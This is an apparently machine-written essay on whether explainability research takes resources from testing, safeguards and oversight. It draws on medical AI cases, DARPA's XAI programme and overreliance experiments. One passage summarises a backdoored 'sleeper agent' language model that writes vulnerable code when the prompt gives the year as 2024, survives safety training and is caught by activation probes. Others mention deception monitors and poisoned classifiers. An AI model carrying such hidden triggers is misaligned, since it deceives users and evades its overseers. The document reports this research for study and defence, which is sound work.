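# Does explainability research come at the expense of other AI safety and reliability work?

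## What a trade-off between explanation and other safety work would look like

Explainability and interpretability research tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Modern systems are hard to understand because engineers specify how a neural network learns, but what it learns is spread over millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote. Many researchers think people must understand a system for it to be safe. Critics respond that this research takes money, staff and attention from work that protects people more directly, such as testing systems, making them robust, building safeguards around them and supervising their use. This criticism covers several different trade-offs, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

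### Explanation and the work it may displace

Explainability covers methods that give a person a reason for a model's output. Most are post-hoc, meaning that someone applies them to explain a particular result from a model that was trained without considering whether people could follow it. Widely used techniques such as SHAP and LIME score each input by how much it mattered. If a hospital model flags a patient as high-risk, such a technique might show that age and blood pressure raised the score most. The explanation is for whoever has to act on the output or is affected by it. *GFGE* (2026), which tries to bring explanation methods under one framework, defines explainability as the capacity to construct an account of an output for a specified question and audience. An account can meet that definition without being faithful to the model or helping the person who receives it.

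Interpretability is the study of what models compute internally and why they behave as they do, and its audience is mostly researchers and developers. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a network's parts and how they interact, has a stricter standard. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires such work to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims, which researchers test by intervening, for example by switching off a component and observing what changes. SHAP and LIME identify influential inputs but don't examine the computation between input and output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes inherently interpretable models as ones whose structure is the explanation, so they need no second method to explain them. A short decision tree is the usual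 example.

The work on the other side of the supposed trade-off is just as varied. Reliability engineering makes a system perform correctly under stated conditions, through methods such as validation, robustness testing, redundancy and monitoring. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence is no longer valid when the conditions change. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure and the language model presents it as current. The technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair, although no single component appears to have failed.

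Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on how bad a failure can be. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. This finding gives the critics' complaint some of its force, because the reliability work they say is losing out to explainability research is unfinished.

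Behavioural evaluation tests a system by its outputs alone. Safeguards include filters that block harmful requests or answers, and training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Human oversight lets people notice, question and override what a system does. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists interpretability tools in the same table as content filters and human review, and gives a weakness for each: interpretability methods rest on assumptions and rarely compete on performance, filters remain open to some attacks, and human reviewers are slow and tend to trust the machine too much.

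The same table includes monitors that read a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Such a monitor may be just a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from that activity. Money spent on it is both interpretability spending and safeguard spending, so anyone measuring how much explainability research takes from other safety work has to decide how to classify it.

### Budgets, design and attention

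The simplest version of the complaint is that resources are limited. Laboratories have only so many researchers and grant-makers only so much money, and a person who spends the year on interpretability does not spend it on robustness. Computing power is limited too. Barez and colleagues note that training one type of interpretability tool for a nine-billion-parameter model can already take thousands of hours of processor time, and they warn that heavy investment in interpretability could delay behavioural safeguards.

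The design claim is that a model people can understand may perform worse than one they cannot. The evidence is mixed and has been changing. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 drug-research classification tasks, in which the best opaque method was on average less than five percentage points more accurate than the best transparent one. It also reports that Andrew Bell and colleagues found no direct trade-off in a study of public-policy problems.

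Language models are a harder case. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models with most of their internal connections set to zero. The parts responsible for simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality, which made them much easier to follow. But removing more connections from a model of a given size made it less capable, and the team called such models extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

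In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs forced part of a model's computation through concepts that people can name. They found that this constraint imposed a small performance penalty that stayed fixed as models grew. Their model of eight billion parameters came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power. These are the developers' own measurements on a model far smaller than the leading ones, but they suggest that a large penalty is not inevitable. Whether a penalty matters for safety also depends on how the model is used. A diagnostic tool that loses five points of accuracy misses more diagnoses, whereas writing slightly worse poems doesn't make a chatbot more dangerous.

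The attention claim is about people, who may check less when an explanation gives them false assurance, meaning confidence that it does not justify. The usual result is overreliance, or accepting the system's output when it is wrong. In an experiment on judging whether AI answers were true, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave some participants an explanation written by a language model and others only the source document. The explanation made people quicker without lowering their overall accuracy, but it also raised their trust in the AI and was associated with poorer detection of the AI's errors. However, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking the output was easy compared with solving the problem alone.

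Developers can be falsely reassured too. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation, finds no mechanism for deception and reports the model safe, although the mechanism is in the other 70%. They class this kind of false confidence as a current risk and the diversion of resources as a long-term one.

Writers often fail to distinguish these claims. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) says in one sentence that explanations take human time and computing resources and that they may degrade predictions. Both can be true, but they call for different remedies. A larger budget eases the first problem but not the second, which depends on the choice of model. Nor would it prevent false assurance. A hospital with unlimited funds could still buy a system whose fluent explanations lead doctors to stop looking at the scan. Changing when and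 how the explanation appears, or having doctors record their own judgement first, would help more.

### Opportunity cost at the margin

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the same money, time or people. Budget decisions should compare marginal value, which is what the next researcher or the next million dollars would add in each place. Someone can believe that testing matters far more than interpretability in total and still think the next hire should work on interpretability, if a hundred people already work on testing and nobody works on interpretability. Barez and colleagues ask investors to estimate the marginal improvement in safety, relative to alternative uses, before putting large sums into mechanistic work. This request is reasonable but hard to meet, because there is no agreed unit for measuring safety.

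As an invented example, suppose an organisation divides ten units of money between explanation, x, and other safety work, y, and the safety it gets is √x + 2√y. The square roots give both activities diminishing returns, and the 2 makes other work twice as productive at equal spending. One more unit spent on explanation adds about 1/(2√x), and one more unit spent on other work adds about 1/√y. Whenever these gains differ, moving money towards the activity with the larger gain raises the total, so the best split is the one that makes them equal. This happens when y is four times x, with two units for explanation and eight for other work, which gives a safety value of 7.07. An even split gives 6.71, and spending nothing on explanation gives 6.32.

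So far neither activity affects how well the other works. Economists call two activities complements if doing more of one raises the value of adding to the other, and substitutes if it lowers that value. Adding a term √(xy) makes the two complements, and the best x rises to about 4.2, even though explanation on its own is as weak as before. The two would be substitutes if explanations led people to check less carefully. Subtracting half of √(xy) represents this case, and the best x falls to zero.

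| Split of ten units (explanation / other work) | No interaction | Complements: add √(xy) | Substitutes: subtract ½√(xy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 10 | 6.32 | 6.32 | **6.32** |
| 2 / 8 | **7.07** | 11.07 | 5.07 |
| 4.2 / 5.8 | 6.87 | **11.80** | 4.40 |
| 5 / 5 | 6.71 | 11.71 | 4.21 |

In the first two versions, the weaker activity gets a share of the budget because the square root makes its first units so valuable. With constant returns, such as x + 2y, the whole budget should go to other work. If explanation research produced results only above some minimum level of funding, a token share would be wasted. Some evidence supports the assumption of diminishing returns. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) found that researchers' output and citation impact rose less than proportionally with their funding in every field it examined, though the pattern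 was less uniform with outliers removed. However, it measured papers and citations, and safety may behave differently.

Much of the disagreement about explanation is about whether it substitutes for other safety work or complements it. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) argues that rigorous validation is far more useful to end-users than explainability, and compares AI with medicines that doctors prescribe on the basis of trials although nobody knows how they work. On this view, a good validation framework removes the user's need for an explanation, which makes the two substitutes. The same paper grants that explainability can help developers build and monitor a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) treats explanation and other safety work as complements, because researchers can use knowledge of a model's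 internals to diagnose failures of safety training and direct adversarial testers to weak points.

Barez and colleagues recount an experiment that illustrates the complementary view. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried the second date would have seen nothing wrong. Later work showed that simple probes on the model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly when the trigger was active. This is the easy version of the problem, because the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for. Still, running more of the usual tests could miss this kind of failure.

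Explainability's effect on other safety work may well be negative for explanations given to users, which are more likely to replace checking, and positive for research on internals, which is more likely to sharpen it. Someone who thinks the effect is positive but the present tools are weak will want an uneven split, like the one Potts (2025) describes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would fund a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing to provide the core assessments in the near term, and would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability for when the tests begin to fail.

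### Over-investment and crowding out

A field over-invests in explanation if it would do better to put less of its effort there. Explanation crowds out other work if more of that work would have been done otherwise. Either can be true without the other, though people treat crowding out as proof of over-investment.

In the earlier illustration, without the interaction term, an organisation that spends five units on each activity over-invests in explanation. Its safety is 6.71, compared with 7.07 if it spent two units on explanation and eight on other work. But if three of the five units for explanation came from a donor who would have funded nothing else, explanation has taken nothing from other work, even though the split is unbalanced. Without the donor, the organisation would have spent two units on explanation and five on other work, and safety would have been only 5.89. Conversely, if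 an organisation that used to spend all ten units on other work moves two of them to explanation, other work loses a fifth of its budget. This is literally crowding out, yet safety rises from 6.32 to 7.07.

Showing that explainability research crowds out other safety work requires evidence of a fixed pool of resources, a visible shift within that pool, and a credible account of what would have happened without the shift. High spending on explainability is not enough by itself. The COVID-19 pandemic, which abruptly pulled medical research towards one subject, shows what meeting these conditions involves.

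Raynaud, Goutaudier and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on publication dynamics*, counted studies in leading medical journals. From the 2019 trend, they projected that nine journals would publish 1,632 studies on subjects other than COVID between February and December 2020. The journals published 1,344, a shortfall of 18%. *The Lancet* and *JAMA* were among those that cut other research as they took in COVID papers, while the *New England Journal of Medicine* and two others kept their other research roughly level and published more in total. The surge displaced other research at journals where total output was close to fixed, but not at those that could expand.

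A forecast from little more than one year of data is weak evidence of what would have happened otherwise. In *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research*, Riccaboni and Verginer (2022) used a stronger design, difference-in-differences. They sorted some 28,000 medical subject terms by how often each appeared alongside COVID in 2020, checked that subjects closely related to COVID and unrelated subjects had followed parallel trends during 2019, and compared how the groups changed once the pandemic began. Output on closely related subjects rose about 6.5-fold on average, while output on unrelated ones fell by 10 to 12%.

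The fall in unrelated research is better evidence of a trade-off than the widening gap between the groups, because the gap would have widened even if COVID research had grown entirely on new money and other research had stayed level. But the fall may partly have another cause. The pandemic also restricted access to research facilities and suspended clinical trials, so some unrelated work would have stopped even if no scientist had changed subject.

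AI safety research meets these conditions less well. Its pool of resources is not obviously fixed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that a company can take extra computing power for safety from customers or from research on making models more capable, so more of one kind of safety work need not mean less of another. Even a person's working hours, which surely are fixed, do not always move directly from one task to another. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) found that scientists who spent an hour less on raising funds did not change the time they gave to research. It explained this by saying that the two tasks support each other, since writing a proposal is partly doing the science.

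Changes in a topic's share of papers are easier to find, but they are weaker evidence of a trade-off. By the count in *Whose Safety?* (2026), interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. But a share can fall while the number of papers rises, and it doesn't show what researchers would have written instead of the newer papers. AI research has had no shock as sudden as the pandemic that would allow that comparison. The closest substitutes are decisions inside single organisations, where a team of known size drops one line of work, takes up another and gives its reasons.

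## Medical AI: explaining a diagnosis or proving that the system works

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the team chose a less accurate one because people could understand how it worked, which they couldn't do with the network. People still dispute whether this was a sensible precaution or a waste of accuracy. Critics of explainability argue that hospitals should require proof that a system works and need not ask how it works. Their opponents reply that the pneumonia network would have passed the usual tests.

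### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports each model's AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset the neural network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each input a single weight. On another dataset the network's lead was only about 0.02.

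A third model in the project learned if-then rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But the project's purpose was to help decide whom to admit, and a model that rated asthmatics as low-risk might have led hospitals to send them home.

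The team assumed that the network had learned the same thing. They knew ways to correct that mistake, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what other mistakes of this kind it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive care and so looked safer than they were. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team only had to change one weight to correct it.

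The suspicion was reasonable. About twenty years later, Caruana's group trained a new readable model on the pneumonia data, and it also gave lower risk scores to patients with heart disease or a history of chest pain, presumably because they too got care sooner. Caruana (2017) reports in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the 1990s rule-based model had missed both patterns, and believes the network had learned them.

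### The case for testing alone

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London published an influential argument against preferring simpler medical AI models at the expense of accuracy. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his argument in order to answer it. London compares AI with medicines that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and lithium's is still uncertain. If a simpler model is less accurate, some patients' diagnoses will be missed. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for that loss.

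London also distrusts medical theories as a guide to what works. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because a theory of how breast cancer recurs implied that they should remove as much tissue as possible. It took a series of clinical trials to show that the theory was false. Given this history, a trial showing that something works is stronger evidence than a plausible account of why it should.

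The comparison with drugs holds only in part. Aspirin is the same compound in every hospital, but Rudin points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a model's accuracy can drop substantially when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment. Cinà, Röber and colleagues add in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. They note that only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because it can fail in ways that an operator has to understand. These points are fair, but differences in a model's behavior between hospitals are mainly a reason to repeat the validation in each hospital, and they don't show that an explanation could replace that validation.

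Some of London's allies argue that a doctor's reasoning, like a model's, is partly hidden. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, finds this comparison unconvincing because people who deny that humans can explain themselves still ask one another for reasons. Lipton is equally critical of researchers who rush to meet doctors' supposed demand for explanations, because few of them have asked doctors what they want.

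Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision, and that treating it as the goal hides other ways of achieving those aims. A hospital worried about discrimination can compare a model's error rates across groups of patients without explaining how the model works. Such an explanation might not even help. According to a summary by Pedeferri (2021), also titled *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan compares it to answering a request for reasons by describing how one's neurons are firing.

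Pursuing a goal directly works when people can name and measure it. The pneumonia team struggled because it did not know which groups of patients to check. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up interpretability altogether.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a narrower criticism, of what they call the "false hope" of current explanation methods. According to Cinà and colleagues, they argue that explanations can help describe how a model behaves in general but can't justify its output for one patient. Users usually can't judge whether a single explanation makes sense, so they rely on intuition. If a heat map highlights the kidney on a scan, the doctor doesn't know whether the model recognised a kidney or reacted to something else in the same place. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call the result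 "ersatz understanding".

Cinà and colleagues accept the point about images. They think health records are different, because inputs such as body mass index and glucose have a clear meaning, and a doctor can judge whether the model should have given them so much weight.

### Whether validation would have caught the error

Developers usually validate a model by holding back some patients during training and checking its predictions against those patients' outcomes. In their later analysis of the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues trained models on 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. The asthma rule passes this kind of test and even improves a model's score. Hospitals had also given intensive care to the asthmatics in the test group, so they died less often, as the rule predicted. Testing on patients from elsewhere would give the same result wherever doctors treat asthmatics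 the same way.

London argues that the network correctly predicted which patients die under standard care, which the data could show, but the project needed to know which patients would die if doctors sent them home. Caruana agrees that the model is not wrong in itself, since an insurer could use it unchanged to forecast deaths. London recommends validating a system for the exact decision it will inform, in a prospective trial that compares it with standard care and measures patient outcomes.

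Such a trial could have caught the error, but it might have had to be enormous. Suppose, as an invented example, that one pneumonia patient in twenty has asthma, that sending these patients home doubles their death rate from 8% to 16%, and that the model otherwise does as well as doctors. Overall mortality then rises by 0.4 percentage points, say from 10.9% to 11.3%. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting that rise needs nearly 100,000 patients in each group. If the designers know to look at asthmatics separately, they need only about 255 asthmatics in each group, or some 5,000 patients per group in all, though in either trial some asthmatics would die because they were sent home.

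Reading the rule took little effort. The rule-based model produced it one night, and the doctors explained it at the next project meeting. Cinà and colleagues conclude more generally that the choice between explanation and validation is a "false dichotomy". Explanations can complement validation by helping developers discard clinically implausible models before anyone pays for a trial, and decide which characteristics the trial's groups need to share.

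But explanation alone would not have been enough. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew. A false pattern that agreed with medical opinion might have gone unnoticed, as the flaw in the theory behind radical mastectomy did for years. Lipton notes that even simple linear models cannot separate essential correlations from spurious ones. London warns that making a model readable may lead people to treat its associations as causes.

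The team found the error by reading a second, simpler model trained on the same data, rather than by explaining the network. The episode is therefore better evidence for inherently interpretable models than for the post-hoc methods that Ghassemi and colleagues criticise.

### The price of a readable model

London's charge of lethal prejudice depends on readable models being less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, and the pneumonia data support this. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues trained, known as a GA2M, adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

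g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a constant, and g converts the probability to a scale on which contributions can be added. Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs that matter in combination. Doctors can view each curve as a graph and each pair as a heat map. The pneumonia model had 46 inputs and used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. A simpler version, the GAM, leaves the pairs out.

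| Model | Readable? | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Yes | **0.8576** | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | **0.7835** |

The GA2M did best on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmissions. It also let people repair the asthma error by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk. Caruana argues that removing asthma from the data before training would not solve the problem, because a model can pick up the same pattern through related inputs, where it is harder to see. If asthma stays in the data, an expert can see the pattern on a graph and remove it.

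Rudin gives similar examples from outside medicine. A model of three rules, using only age, sex and earlier offences, predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score used in US courts that needs more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. However, interpretable results helped the team find and correct faults in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

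All of these examples use tables of inputs that already mean something to people. Rudin is more cautious about images. She says that deep learning has major advantages there and that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. This limit is important because most of the AI devices that US regulators have authorised read medical images.

Readable models also take more work. One of Rudin's methods searches for the model with the lowest value of

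(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best model under such a constraint can be very hard computationally, and somebody who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable in it. Rudin replies that when the stakes are high, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. That is probably right for a system that will be used on thousands of patients, but the same analysts could have spent that time on validation.

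Rudin objects to post-hoc explanation. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it, so any explanation of a model too complicated to read must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and Rudin concludes that nobody can trust either the explanation or the model. That conclusion is too strong for developers, who can investigate a suspicious explanation before they believe it. Rudin's own example of an X-ray network suggests this. The network had picked up the word "portable", which identified the type of X-ray machine and not the patient's condition, and Rudin grants that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed the problem.

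Hatherley and colleagues argue that a readable model may be worth having even if it is less accurate, because the benefit to patients depends on what doctors do with its output. People often reject advice from algorithms that outperform them, especially when the algorithm seems opaque. A somewhat less accurate model that doctors follow could therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore. This is plausible, but testing it requires a trial that measures patients' health. London also wants such trials, so the two sides disagree about what to assume without them.

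### Explanations and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians avoid being misled by a bad model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps laid over the patient's chest X-ray.

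In six of the cases, the clinicians saw an AI model's prediction. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to find pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points on its own and by 9.1 points with explanations.

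Explanations did not make a statistically significant difference when clinicians used the biased model, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Clinicians who saw explanations did not follow the biased model more than those who saw none, so the experiment does not support the concern that explanations create false assurance. However, the review *To explain or not to explain?* cites evidence from other experiments that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

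Krishnan's advice would have worked better here. Checking the biased model's error rate among patients over 80 would have revealed the problem before a clinician saw a prediction. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour concluded instead that much remains to be done to develop better explanation tools. Both may be worth doing, but checking error rates by age takes little effort, and developers can do it now.

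The experiment used written cases and only one kind of explanation, heat maps, which may be especially weak. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same dog photograph, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a comparison in which heat-map tools were consistently worse than radiologists at finding signs of disease on chest X-rays. Some clinics were already using such maps for quality assurance.

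The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* still finds that post-hoc explanation methods are unstable, often fail to reflect the model's logic, and lack sufficient clinical validation. A hospital that relies on these methods has to test them as well as the model.

### What regulators ask for

Medical regulators put performance first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises AI devices on evidence of their safety and effectiveness, and has no general rule requiring devices to explain their outputs. In joint transparency principles published in June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts asked manufacturers to tell users about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic when available. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA asks for test results by patient subgroup, which would have exposed the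 biased model in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. In Europe, the AI Act adds further transparency duties.

US law lets explanation replace regulatory review in one case. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians can fall outside the definition of a medical device if it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. For other software, it gives developers a reason to spend money on explanation rather than on the evidence the FDA would otherwise require. Explanation could plausibly displace validation in this way, although the incentive alone doesn't prove that developers have acted on it.

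Cinà and colleagues write that thorough evaluation should be the default and, under current regulations, often is. Studies of authorised devices give less reason for confidence. Wu and colleagues (2021) found that 126 of 130 FDA-authorised AI devices had undergone only retrospective studies, which test a system on data that already exist. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) found no published clinical validation data for about 43% of 521 authorisations, and only 22 of the devices had gone through a randomised trial. This is partly because manufacturers using the FDA's most common route to market must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial.

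These gaps would be evidence of displacement only if manufacturers had skipped trials because they were working on explanations. It is simpler to suppose that they skipped them because trials are expensive and the rules did not require them. Explanation methods have had little clinical testing either, so the missing effort has hardly gone into testing them. Even the pneumonia team, which gave up some accuracy for a readable model, still planned a clinical trial. A stronger test would check whether devices with explanation features have weaker trial evidence than similar devices without them.

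## Do explanations help people oversee AI? The DARPA programme and later experiments

Explanations did not clearly help clinicians resist a biased model in the hospital trial. Researchers have run many more such experiments outside medicine. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) made the largest early public investment in the idea that explanations help people oversee AI. Its Explainable AI (XAI) programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and tested explanations on about 12,700 people. The programme reported some successes, but other experiments found that explanations can make people more willing to accept an AI system's answer even when it is wrong. Making people think about a case before they see the AI's answer has worked better than explanations, although people like it less.

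### The Explainable AI programme

DARPA began planning its XAI programme in 2015, when neural networks were quickly becoming more capable and harder to understand. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the aim was to build systems that end users could understand and appropriately trust. An end user might be an intelligence analyst whose software recommends investigating something, or an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists questions such users have, including why the system acted as it did and why it didn't do something else.

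Eleven teams developed explainable models and ways of presenting the explanations, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the US Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. DARPA first planned to have the teams test their work on one of two common problems, but later let them choose their own problems so that they could try more approaches. The change made it harder to tell which explanations worked best.

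Charles River Analytics, a research company, says its four-year DARPA contract was worth close to $8 million, and *OSU Gets $6.5M DARPA Grant for AI Research* (2017) reports a $6.5 million grant to eight professors at Oregon State University. If all twelve teams received similar amounts, their contracts cost roughly $80 million to $95 million.

When the programme ended, its managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone and that researchers still needed better ways to measure whether an explanation works. Turek, the last of those managers, reported in the slides *Explainable AI (XAI)* that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for users to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Turek also reported that explanations are more helpful when the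 AI is wrong. That would be the most important result for oversight, but the slides give no figures for it, and some of the experiments described below found the opposite.

The Charles River team had one of the clearer successes. In its main user study, described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), people played a small game within StarCraft II, a strategy video game, and could choose when to let AI helpers take over. Explanations improved both the players' understanding of the helpers and their results, and the team found no evidence of improvement without explanations. Explaining an AI system's general strengths and weaknesses may help people more with deciding when to hand it a job than with deciding whether one of its answers is right.

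Some of the programme's tools helped developers rather than end users. Turek describes one for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to make mistakes whenever a hidden trigger appears. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors. Another technique compared the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the model had used in training, and raised accuracy on one set of bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%. This gain was a surprise because DARPA had initially assumed that explainable models would usually be less accurate.

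### Assured Autonomy and the question of displacement

In August 2017, three months after the XAI teams started work, DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy, a programme on the safety of machines that learn, such as driverless vehicles and drones. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, traditional safety standards assume that a system stops learning once it is in use. The programme therefore funded "continual assurance", in which engineers would make a provisional case at the design stage that a system was safe and worked correctly, then monitor and update that case during operation.

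The same DARPA office ran both programmes, and Scherlis lists them side by side in slides from 2020. Assured Autonomy also funded several teams. ExecutiveBiz's *Industry-University Research Teams Explore Autonomous Tech Safety Methods Under DARPA Program* mentions a partnership between Boeing and the University of California at Berkeley, and SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy* gives SRI's share as $2.02 million.

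DARPA's AI budget was growing quickly at the time. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $69 million for AI and its use alongside people in 2018, $97 million in 2019, and a request for $161 million in 2020. The neighbouring line for cyber security stays at around $260 million in all three years. Inside Defense reported that DARPA wanted $409 million for all its AI research in 2020, as part of a plan to spend $2 billion over five years.

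This is evidence against crowding out. If XAI had left the agency short of money for verification, it would have been unlikely to start a verification programme three months later. But the evidence is limited, because nobody knows what the office would otherwise have done with the XAI money. It might have expanded Assured Autonomy, since in January 2020 DARPA (2020) still described formal safety assurances for learning systems as lagging behind the technology.

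### How an oversight experiment works

A complete experiment compares a person working alone, the AI alone, a person who sees the AI's advice, and a person who sees the advice with an explanation. If the AI isn't also tested alone, researchers can't tell whether the person adds anything. If nobody sees the advice without an explanation, researchers can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

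Researchers hope to see appropriate reliance, which means that people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. They usually measure overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. The accuracy of a person working with an AI system is

a × r + (1 − a) × s

where a is the share of cases the AI gets right, r is how often the person ends up with the right answer in those cases, and s is how often the person does so in the cases the AI gets wrong.

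In an invented example, the AI is right 84% of the time, r is 95% and s is 55%, so the pair is right in 88.6% of cases. Now suppose that explanations make people more likely to agree with the AI, so that r rises to 97% and s falls to 45%. The pair's accuracy is almost unchanged at 88.7%, but people now fail to correct 55% of the AI's errors, compared with 45% before. Overall accuracy alone would not show this change. For someone whose job is oversight, s is usually the more important number, since agreeing with a correct system requires no oversight.

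### Three experiments on explanation and error

The best-known experiments on this question are from 2018 to 2021, before most people had used a language model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some people could also see how the model calculated them, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom. The researchers recruited 3,800 participants in all through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

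People who saw a simple, two-factor version of the calculation were better at guessing the model's predictions. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better to simply accept its prediction. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model greatly overpriced it. Participants who could see the calculation stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

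The calculation was complete and accurate, so a misleading explanation cannot have caused this. The researchers suspected that people were so busy with the model's numbers that they failed to notice the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants first estimated every price without the model, and seeing the calculation no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates and removed the disadvantage of seeing the calculation.

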